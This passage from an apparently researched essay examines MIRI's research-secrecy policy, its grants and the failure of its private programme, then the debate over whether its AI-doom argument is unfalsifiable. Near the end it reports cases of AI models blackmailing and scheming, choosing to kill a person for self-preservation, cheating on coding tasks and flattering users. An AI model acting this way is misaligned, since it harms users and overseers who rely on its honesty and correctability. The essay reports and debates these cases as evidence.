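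MIRI had expected this before the reviews began. It predicted that reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is correct, a donor learns very little from an unimpressed reviewer. But the reviews went against some of Soares's more specific predictions. He gave the reflection paper a 10 per cent chance of a "good" verdict from external reviewers, and its only external reviewer praised it. He said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer found problems serious enough to leave the main theorem unproved as written. The external reviewers therefore told MIRI's leadership something it had not known, even though they lacked the context MIRI considered necessary.

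### The result that external reviewers did not see

Logical induction received no external review. When Open Philanthropy was commissioning reviews, MIRI had not written up the result and asked them to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

The external reviewers judged two preliminary results, inductive coherence and the paper on delays, without seeing logical induction, the result that in MIRI's view made them worthwhile. Soares agreed that neither was particularly compelling alone. Inductive coherence respected logical relationships, for example by never giving two incompatible statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. The algorithm in the other paper learned from statistical patterns. The simple ways of doing these two things seemed to conflict, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction.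 Confidentiality was only part of the reason the reviewers hadn't seen it, since writing it up would have taken time anyway.

A year later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of the finished paper on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Another reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong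 endorsement.

A philosopher of science objected to this decision in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She noted that the grant was more than twice the size of a prestigious European starting grant of about €1.5 million and seemed to depend on one anonymous expert. She asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated MIRI, and it replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. MIRI had not answered her question about its publications. She thought a panel of experts should have assessed MIRI's methods and record as well as the importance of its subject.

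Her complaint was about a secret review of a public paper. Anyone who distrusted the anonymous expert could ask another expert to check the same proofs in "Logical Induction." After November 2018, donors could not do this with most of MIRI's new results.

### Larger grants without new public reviews

In 2016, Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. It said it would then probably want a stronger case for the agenda that was easier to evaluate, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. The two years ended shortly before MIRI announced its policy.

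| Grant | Amount | Average per year | Technical assessment Open Philanthropy cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Reviews of five results |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | One new review of logical induction, unpublished |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | No new one |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | $3.85 million | No new one |

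Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI supplemented its 2017 grant, and Open Philanthropy added to it that November. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy used the same method in 2020. In both announcements, it wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against the grant had changed little since its earlier write-ups. It published no new technical review with either grant and did not say whether committee members had seen any undisclosed research. MIRI calculated that the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, or about 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

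Pooling judgments can cancel out individual members' errors, but it doesn't add information that none of them has. If everyone on the committee relied on the 2016 and 2017 reviews, their average judgment was based on those reviews too. The committee could still have had good reasons to give more. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI partly for raising neglected questions, bringing people into the field and thinking unlike other AI safety groups, and a funder can judge all of that without reading a proof. The grants therefore show that a large funder had confidence in MIRI as an organisation. They are weak evidence that its private research was going well, and a smaller donor who treated them as a technical endorsement would have read too much into them.

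### What silence tells a donor

An analyst writing as Larks published a yearly review for AI safety donors, comparing each organisation's output with its budget. Larks had admired MIRI's research and donated to MIRI for many years. In the December 2018 review, Larks called MIRI's new policy of keeping research private by default "very awkward to deal with", because MIRI had published almost nothing that year except a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*. MIRI's spending then rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019.

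Larks accepted that some safety research might need to stay secret, and that a donor who insisted on seeing results would be paying people to reveal hazards. But a group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were hiding wrongdoing. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important, but Larks pointed out that talented, reclusive teams have spent years on pointless projects. A donor who knows that researchers are honest still cannot rule out that they are deceiving themselves in this way.

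Larks considered several ways round the problem. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but Larks knew of few organisations that met this standard and did not think MIRI was one. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing but keep the hazardous ideas secret. Or major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, though if MIRI was doing this, it had not told Larks. In 2018 Larks stopped donating to MIRI, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, and also noted that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves.

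Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a donor should read into silence. Suppose the donor starts with a 30 per cent chance that a group has strong results. With no secrecy policy, suppose that strong groups stay silent 10 per cent of the time and weak groups 70 per cent. If the group then publishes nothing, the chance that it has strong results is

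(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.52, or about 6%.

Now suppose the group keeps results private by default, so that it would stay silent 90 per cent of the time with strong results and 95 per cent of the time with weak ones. The same calculation gives

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935, or about 29%.

A donor learns almost nothing from the silence of a group that keeps its research private by default. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from MIRI's silence after 2018 that it had failed, as one might with a university department that stopped publishing. The policy protects a strong group from unfair suspicion, but it also makes a weak group harder to identify. If a group normally publishes its work, the donor's initial 30 per cent estimate that it is strong rises to 56 per cent when it publishes and falls to 6 per cent when it doesn't. If the group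 is private by default, it stays silent about 94 per cent of the time, and its silence lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point.

The calculation also assumes that strong and weak groups are equally likely to adopt such a policy. If weak groups were twice as likely to do so, the donor's estimate would drop from 30 to about 18 per cent on the announcement. MIRI's history counts against treating its announcement this way, because before secrecy could serve as an excuse, it had already published logical induction and had worried about releasing it. Five silent years would lower the estimate from 30 per cent to about 25 if each year gave independent evidence at the rates above, but the years probably aren't independent, since one policy explains all five.

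Vanessa Kosoy, whose own research MIRI funded, thought it was fair to judge an alignment organisation by its public output alone, but argued that keeping some work private does not disqualify it. A donor can ask whether the public work is worth the whole budget and treat anything else as a bonus. This gives a cautious lower estimate of the organisation's value, but for MIRI it leaves out most of the research, so a donor might reject the organisation even if its private work was excellent.

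### What publication allowed philosophers to find

Functional decision theory is an example of what outsiders could do when MIRI did publish. Under the theory, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in any accurate prediction of the agent. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, a leading academic theory, recommends taking both boxes because your choice can't change their contents. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box because the predictor was in effect running the same procedure as you.

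The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been revised once and the editors rejected it. In December 2018 he took the unusual step of publishing his report, and explained why the theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers. In one of his examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born. He prefers a miserable life to none, so the theory tells him to have the child, even though nothing he does now could prevent his own birth.

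William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and a founder of effective altruism, published another critique in 2019. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is harmless but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note telling you so. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though the bomb will kill you.

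A defender can point out that people disposed to choose left almost always find no bomb and save $100, and die only when the predictor errs. Even if you value your life at a trillion dollars, the expected cost of that risk is 10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, or a trillionth of a dollar. MacAskill answers that you can already see the bomb, so the average over other cases should not matter to you.

He also questioned whether the theory is well defined. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different functions if it means the same thing in both countries. Physics alone doesn't settle which description is correct, yet the theory's advice depends on which other systems compute the same function as you.

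Abram Demski of MIRI replied to MacAskill, and philosophers have not settled the dispute. Larks thought both critiques largely missed their target but showed that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they were criticising. Larks expected secrecy to isolate the researchers further from academia. Publication could also bring MIRI approval, as when *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, accepted a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

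Philosophers needed an exact statement of the theory to raise these objections, but they didn't need inside knowledge. MacAskill could not have asked when two systems compute the same function without knowing that the theory depended on the answer. Soares's 2018 outline of the private research contained no definition that critics could test in this way.

The case also shows that low interest from academics is an imperfect guide to quality. In 2017 Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, mainly because the few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied it thought so. He attributed its lack of advocates in the profession to social barriers and poor communication. He did not extend this explanation to the rest of agent foundations, because no comparable group of AI experts had studied that work and been impressed by it. He gave that work about a 10 per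 cent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, even if it reached maturity.

### How much scrutiny there was to lose

In a reply to Larks's 2019 review, Ben Pace argued that MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default had made little difference to outside scrutiny. He didn't think outsiders had checked the work substantially more when it was open, since most of academia and industry had no interest in it. A few people who wrote on LessWrong, including Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, did engage with it, and he regretted that they no longer could. But he recalled that Christiano and Dai had mostly said they did not see why the research would work, and he thought it unlikely that either would have proved that it couldn't. He trusted MIRI because of how its leaders reasoned, and his trust had never depended on outside experts.

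Pace is largely right that MIRI's work received little scrutiny. Open Philanthropy had to commission its reviewers, and it could find only one external reviewer for the reflection paper. Willing and competent readers were both scarce before 2018. But the few who read MIRI's work had large effects. In 2016 they found a gap in a proof, and their verdicts helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI a third of the annual sum it might have given. The following year, one favourable review of logical induction helped MIRI win a grant seven and a half times as large. When another commenter reminded Pace of the Open Philanthropy evaluations, he agreed that they were a reason for MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

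If a group publishes its work, a critic can also examine a neglected paper years later, when the subject becomes important or someone with the right training takes an interest. Schwarz read the decision theory paper because a journal asked him to, and MIRI did not need to know in advance that he would be a useful critic.

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, defended the policy on different grounds. He worried very little about losing criticism from people who would not have engaged deeply with the research. He cited Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had written that in nearly a decade of public explanation, unexpected commenters had hardly ever changed his organisation's views, and that its useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people, most of whom its staff already knew. Shlegeris added that alignment lacked a research culture like that of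 physics, where people have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument fail. He thought researchers with different intuitions might do better to work separately for a while and see who made progress.

Some of the 2016 reviews support him. One external reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers lacked "computer science sensibilities", then admitted to having looked at only a few of their other papers, and not very carefully. MIRI could do little with such a remark. But an outside specialist can know more than MIRI's staff about one part of the programme without understanding the whole strategy. The reviewer who found the faulty proof knew online learning, the paper's branch of machine learning, while MIRI's staff, as Soares admitted, were not "natives to this subfield".

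Shlegeris also acknowledged that MIRI rarely changed its strategy even after talking to deeply engaged critics such as Christiano, though individual researchers, including himself, often changed their minds. He took this as a reason to expect little from more public discussion. It could equally mean that MIRI was not responding well to good criticism, and he allowed that the organisation might be too confused about the subject to benefit. But people outside MIRI can use criticism too. Even if MIRI changes nothing, a donor who reads an unanswered objection can give the money to someone else, and a recruit can choose another problem.

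Shlegeris wrote that the policy meant MIRI engaged less with critics, which probably made it more likely that MIRI was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking. He was more concerned about losing help from outsiders like Christiano, who had contributed to MIRI's research and now had less access to it. MIRI could keep that help without publishing, since Christiano and Dewey had both reviewed logical induction in 2016 while it was still confidential.

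## What became of the undisclosed research

MIRI gave up on its main private research programme two years after announcing the policy, and it does not appear to have published a technical account of the work since. Outsiders can follow the programme's progress only through MIRI's short yearly reports.

### The progress reports

The announcement, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), was hopeful. Soares wrote that no one involved expected the new research to fail soon, and that some hoped it might eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. MIRI also expected the work to expand more easily than agent foundations had, because good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares said MIRI had long-term models of which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list those achievements.

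MIRI's *2018 in review* (May 2019) described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant". It reported that this progress was in line with MIRI's high expectations but significantly slower than MIRI would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

Soares was less satisfied by December 2019, when MIRI (2019) quoted him in a fundraising appeal. He had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week. The team might notice, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he did not name. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. He had expected more exciting results by then but still thought they would come "reasonably soon". MIRI was about to have a research team of 20 and planned to hire around ten more people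 by the end of 2021.

Soares wrote in MIRI's December 2020 update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI also linked the decision to the pandemic. Many of its researchers had spent the year living and working together in rural areas, and found they got feedback on ideas sooner and changed direction more often. Some of the project's staff then left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others began new experiments.

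| Year | MIRI's total spending | What MIRI reported about the private research |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Significant progress, but slower than it would have liked |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Steady progress, disappointing concrete results |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | Largely failed |

The 2020 figure was an estimate, and MIRI (2025) later put that year's spending at $7.7 million. The totals cover all of MIRI's work, including agent foundations, workshops and administration. In 2018 they included about $300,000 for securing and fitting out a new office and $170,000 for internships, and in 2020 they included the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic. MIRI broke its spending down by type of cost, not by research programme, so outsiders know only that the private research cost less than the roughly $17 million MIRI spent over the three years.

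A careful donor could have noticed that MIRI always reported slower progress than it wanted, but could not have told whether Soares's sense of becoming less confused was a good sign of results to come. In December 2019 he believed the team was on "a productive track", and within a year he no longer did. He was better placed than anyone to judge, so the episode suggests that researchers' own sense of progress is a poor guide for donors even when they report it honestly.

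### Three possible causes

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Another team should try again if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. If the problem was too hard, it might be worth returning to with more people or better tools.

To tell them apart, an outsider would need different kinds of evidence:

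| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Poor execution | Code and schedules showing that the team never finished the experiments it had planned, or built them incorrectly |
| A very hard problem | A precise statement of the problem, and several competent attempts that got stuck in the same place |
| A flawed theory | An experiment that the team ran correctly and that came out differently from what the theory implied, or a proof that two of its assumptions conflict |

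MIRI has published hardly any of this. Its 2018 remark about software difficulties hints at problems of execution, but nearly every programming project has such difficulties. The December 2020 update also reported that many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. That suggests they had found no decisive argument against it, though people who have spent years on a theory may be slow to abandon it. The list of short-term feats that Soares mentioned in 2018 would have helped most, because an outsider could have checked which feats the team had attempted, which it had achieved, and whether it had quietly replaced any with easier ones.

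Publication might not have settled the question. Soares had access to all the evidence and still couldn't decide between the three causes, which can also occur together. An outside specialist might have done better with one part, as the reviewer who found the faulty proof in 2016 did. For instance, an experienced Haskell programmer could have judged whether the code was a fair test of the ideas without an opinion about alignment.

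### What an unpublished failure costs

Someone who wants to replace gradient descent today can learn from MIRI's reports that a capable team tried for several years and gave up, but not which designs the team tried or where each one failed.

News of a failure without the details can make a second team usefully cautious, but it can also mislead. A team may drop a promising idea because it sounds similar to something MIRI failed at, while a more confident team may assume that MIRI was merely incompetent and repeat its mistakes. In 2018, Soares listed duplicated effort among the drawbacks of delaying publication, but he was thinking of other people rediscovering MIRI's successes. Duplicated failures are harder to notice because the second team may not publish either.

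There were reasons not to publish the details in 2020. MIRI thought it might carry some of the theory into later plans, and a failed project can contain ideas that work. These reasons have since weakened. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away. Soares argued in 2018 that spillover matters less when AGI is close. If so, publishing an abandoned alternative to gradient descent has become less hazardous. But short timelines also make staff time more valuable, and writing an account of the project would take a lot of it, particularly now that some of the people who did the work have left.

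### The missing tiling paper

In 2018, Soares announced only one specific result, his solution to the original tiling agents problem, which is how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. MIRI began publishing on this problem in 2013. It matters for safety because an AI system might redesign itself, and its designers would want its safeguards to survive.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a toy version of the problem. A user either offers a program some chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. An obvious rule is to accept a successor only after finding a proof that it and all its possible successors will take the chocolate.

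Under this rule, the program can't even accept an exact copy of itself. It would have to prove that whatever the copy proves to be safe really is safe. Because the copy uses the same system of proof, the program would be proving that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can already prove S. Let S be the false statement that some chocolate-refusing program is safe. A system that could prove that all its own safety proofs are reliable could therefore also prove S, which would make it untrustworthy.

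Payor avoided this problem by requiring slightly less. His program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor takes the chocolate and that a proof of the same kind will exist for every program the successor accepts. It doesn't have to conclude in advance that all those future proofs are correct. A program that follows this rule accepts a copy of itself. Payor considered the solution brittle because the program still rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists. He acknowledged that someone had suggested the basic idea 13 years earlier and asked readers for references to other work.

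He did not mention Soares's solution, though he had joined MIRI's research staff in 2018, the year Soares announced it. He may never have seen it or may have been unable to discuss it. Without a paper, outsiders can't tell whether Soares had found the same trick, something much stronger, or a flawed argument.

In its 2018 fundraising appeal, MIRI called its recent public results on agent foundations "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers, one by Soares on tiling agents and one by Evan Hubinger and others on inner alignment. The inner alignment paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and MIRI said it was "extremely happy" with the new research and conversations the paper prompted elsewhere. MIRI did not list the tiling paper among its major write-ups of 2019.

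Soares's undisclosed work on tiling does not appear to have come out since. In July 2026, MIRI's publications list contained nothing by him on the subject later than *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report he wrote with Fallenstein. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts on tiling, has nothing by him after January 2015. Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, released a tiling result in 2018, but it concerned agents that use logical induction, and MIRI warned readers not to confuse it with Soares's.

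Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI, but that November he still considered tiling an open research area. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he called it perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but knew of no other past contributor who was still working on it. He wrote that there were "many unpublished results and ideas", and he hoped to bring a few newcomers up to date through a training programme. He was not being paid for this. Unpublished ideas can disappear when only one person is still working on them, even if nobody decides to keep them secret.

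The missing paper may matter less than it once did. Demski told a commenter that he had lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because he expected results about agents that reason with probabilities to be strong enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of that kind. If Soares's solution belongs to the older, logical approach, it might now be mostly of historical interest, but then it is also hard to see what danger would prevent its release. Soares's own explanation in 2018 was that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

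### From research to public warnings

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supporting its existing research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One staff member publicly disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. MIRI (2024) confirmed the change at the end of that year.

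In 2018 Soares wanted MIRI to leave outreach to others. By 2025 he and Yudkowsky were promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that building superintelligent AI with present methods will cause human extinction. MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that studied how countries could verify and enforce a halt to AI development. It was trying to persuade the public without the finished theory of alignment it had once expected to offer.

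MIRI's publication list also changed. It has twelve articles for 2016, seven for 2017, two for 2018, three for 2020 and 2021 together, and none for 2022 or 2023. The seven for 2024 and 2025 are all on governance. The list leaves out most forum posts, so it understates the public research, but no entry describes the private programme's methods or results. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) introduced a news service about AI and reported six more governance papers. The latest posts on MIRI's blog in November 2026 were also about policy and public communication. An account of the old research could exist somewhere less prominent, or MIRI could have shared one privately.

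MIRI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the rule that research stays private by default. During the 2025 fundraiser, a staff member wrote that MIRI had adopted this stance "years ago", which leaves open whether it still applies. MIRI said at the time that it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research, but did not explain how it decided what to publish. The governance team publishes its work because policymakers have to read it. Even if the rule still applies, it affects a much smaller part of MIRI's work than it once did.

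### The request for a list of outputs

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. A commenter assumed that MIRI had withheld most of its work because of information hazards, and suggested that it publish a list of its outputs and budgets for the last several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter said, MIRI could still give the hours spent, the general type of project and whether the work was continuing.

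The staff member replied that this explanation was "a little overrepresented". Fear of speeding up AI was why MIRI had made its research private, but not why it didn't publish complete lists of outputs and budgets. MIRI mainly wanted the flexibility to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. It did publish some lists and budgets. Donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money, the staff member wrote, since MIRI did not intend to become that predictable.

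The commenter was not satisfied, and pointed out that other charities with changeable plans still explain which projects worked and how they know. The staff member then gave a personal assessment, calling agent foundations and the book great successes. The staff member said a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing, without specifying whether this was the end of the programme that began in 2017 or a later project. In the staff member's view, projects seemed to work only when somebody with a clear vision was in charge. The staff member also thought MIRI was "pretty calibrated", meaning that its projects succeeded about as often as it predicted.

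That last claim would be valuable to a donor if MIRI published the forecasts behind it. The public record is less encouraging. Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 were mostly higher than his scores for the published work, though much of the research was private. In 2019, Soares expected exciting results before long, and he was wrong. MIRI could release old forecasts without revealing technical ideas by describing each project only vaguely.

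The reply is also evidence that part of MIRI's silence comes from a preference about how to run an organisation. A donor who attributes all of the silence to danger will therefore excuse too much of it. The preference may be sensible for a group that tries risky projects, but it doesn't deserve the deference people give to a claim that disclosure could be catastrophic.

Many donors were willing to accept MIRI's terms. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 of them gave $1.8 million, which a matching grant raised to $3.4 million. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. This money was mainly for books, public appearances and policy papers that anyone can read, so it is weak evidence of whether donors would still support a programme they could not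 see.

### Whether secrecy was to blame

The failure of MIRI's private research does not show that privacy caused it. Most attempts to find new foundations for a technology fail, and MIRI's was extremely ambitious. Suppose that nine in ten such programmes fail when researchers work in the open, and 19 in 20 fail when they work in secret. Secrecy would then do serious harm by halving the chance of success, but it would make failure only about 6 per cent more likely, so one failed programme would be very weak evidence of that harm.

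Soares had predicted that the policy would significantly speed up research on net, but MIRI reported slow progress every year until it stopped. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, so the reports neither support nor refute his prediction. Outside critics might have found a fatal flaw earlier, as one did when Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI finally described its project to another researcher. They might equally have argued for years about whether the approach was worth trying, as they had with agent foundations.

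MIRI deserves credit for how it reported the failure. It could have kept reporting steady progress for some time, because nobody outside had the evidence to expose the failure and Open Philanthropy had given it a large two-year grant earlier in 2020. Instead, its leaders admitted within about two years of announcing the policy that the project they had been most excited about had not worked. They also held no formal fundraiser that winter because they did not yet have solid plans to offer donors. This makes it less likely that MIRI was using secrecy to hide poor results, one of the worries that a donor like Larks had to consider. It also makes it more likely that the earlier, more optimistic reports honestly stated what Soares thought, although they turned out to be bad forecasts.

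## Whether "closed" and "unfalsifiable" are the same complaint

By 2025 MIRI was mainly asking the public to believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, rather than asking donors to trust research they couldn't read. Some critics object that no evidence could count against MIRI's argument for this. Their objection is easily confused with the older complaint about secrecy, because in both cases outsiders can't check MIRI's claims.

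A claim is closed if outsiders can't see it or the evidence for it. It is untested if nobody independent has checked it. It is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. A group can open a closed claim by releasing it with its evidence, and a competent outsider can test an untested one. Publishing an unfalsifiable claim doesn't make it falsifiable, because the people making the claim still have to say what it rules out.

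Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the sociologist Robert Merton listed the open sharing of findings and organised scepticism as separate norms of science. A closed group breaks the norm of sharing, but a field that publishes everything still breaks the norm of scepticism if it checks nothing.

### Popper's criterion and the reply to it

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something people could observe. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by a definite amount. If astronomers had measured no bending during the 1919 eclipse, the result would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another risks his life to save the child, Adler's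 theory could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, so neither could count against it.

Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of thought, and he did not claim that every unfalsifiable statement is false. "Somewhere there is a planet with blue grass" may be true, though no search could refute it.

Other philosophers replied that scientists rarely drop a theory after one failed prediction, and are often right not to. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Imre Lakatos concluded that people should judge a whole research programme over time. In a healthy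 programme, researchers keep making new predictions that succeed, while in a declining one they only adjust the theory to explain results after they arrive.

On this view, defenders of an argument about AI can fairly reinterpret one surprising result. But if they reinterpret every surprising result and never predict anything new, the argument loses credibility even though no single observation has refuted it.

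### Secret claims that could fail and published claims that could not

Soares's unreleased solution to the tiling agents problem is closed, but a mathematician who saw it could easily refute it by finding a gap in the proof. (Popper wrote about observations, but an error in a proof plays the same part in mathematics.) By contrast, anyone may publish the sentence "sooner or later, an AI system will cause a disaster", but no number of safe years would count against it because it sets no date.

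| Claim | Can outsiders see it? | Has anyone independent checked it? | Could anything count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's solution to the tiling problem | No | Not publicly | Yes, a gap in the proof |
| MIRI's 2016 theorem on unbounded delays | Yes | Yes, a reviewer found an error in its proof | Yes |
| "Sooner or later, an AI system will cause a disaster" | Yes | Nobody can | No |

Published research can also go untested. Navaie examined ten published alignment papers for signs of good practice, covering training from human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie chose the criteria and did all the coding alone, and with only ten papers the true rate of independent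 checking could be as high as 28 per cent. Somebody may also have checked a paper after it appeared. Still, the result suggests that few people might have checked MIRI's work after 2018 even if all of it had been published, which fits how little scrutiny its earlier papers received.

Closed claims can also look unfalsifiable from outside. Someone who knows only that MIRI had "private reasons" for a belief can't name an observation that would count against those reasons, even if MIRI's staff could name several.

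### MIRI's public argument

MIRI's argument about superintelligence is public despite nondisclosure. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Introduction*, they direct readers with objections to a free online supplement and invite questions it doesn't cover.

They argue that current training methods give an AI preferences that nobody chose and nobody can predict. They say that once such systems are more powerful than people, the systems will pursue those preferences and kill everyone as a side effect. Engineers can experiment while an AI is too weak to resist correction, but their methods must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to defeat humanity. A reader can examine each of these steps without access to MIRI's private research.

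The argument is partly untested. Researchers can study the preferences of existing systems, but they can't ethically build a superintelligence to see whether it kills everyone. Navaie makes the same point about safety claims in general, which nobody may "test to failure" when failure could destroy civilisation. The dispute is therefore about whether the argument implies anything people could observe before a superintelligence exists.

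### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who worked on Kwa's team.) They have a stake in the question, and open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

They accept that a prediction about future systems, such as an unfriendly superintelligence, can be credible before anyone has seen one, if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

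They then consider six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares list as support for the view that AIs acquire "alien" drives:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic outbursts.
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
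- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. They add that the behaviour is rare.

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour in their book. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's claim to be friendly very weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it made such claims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. They argue that the co-worker could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

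Finally, they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of adapting their theory after the fact, which is essentially how Lakatos describes a declining programme. They write that neither man foresaw that language models would become the leading approach, or that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet both maintain that their theory was always compatible with these developments.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable conflicts with another part of the essay. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If the theory predicts such plots and they don't appear, it is falsifiable and the evidence counts against it. Both criticisms can be right only if the theory once made predictions that failed and its defenders then weakened it until it made none. To show that,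 a critic would need to compare dated predictions from before language models with what Yudkowsky and Soares say now. The essay describes this history in a paragraph but does not quote the earlier predictions.

### What the six cases commit their authors to

Yudkowsky and Soares cannot cite the cases as evidence and also hold that current systems are irrelevant. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement, they write that the cases look just like what the theory of alien drives predicts, and unlike what the theory that AIs are easy to make nice predicts. If the cases support the theory of alien drives, their absence would have counted against it.

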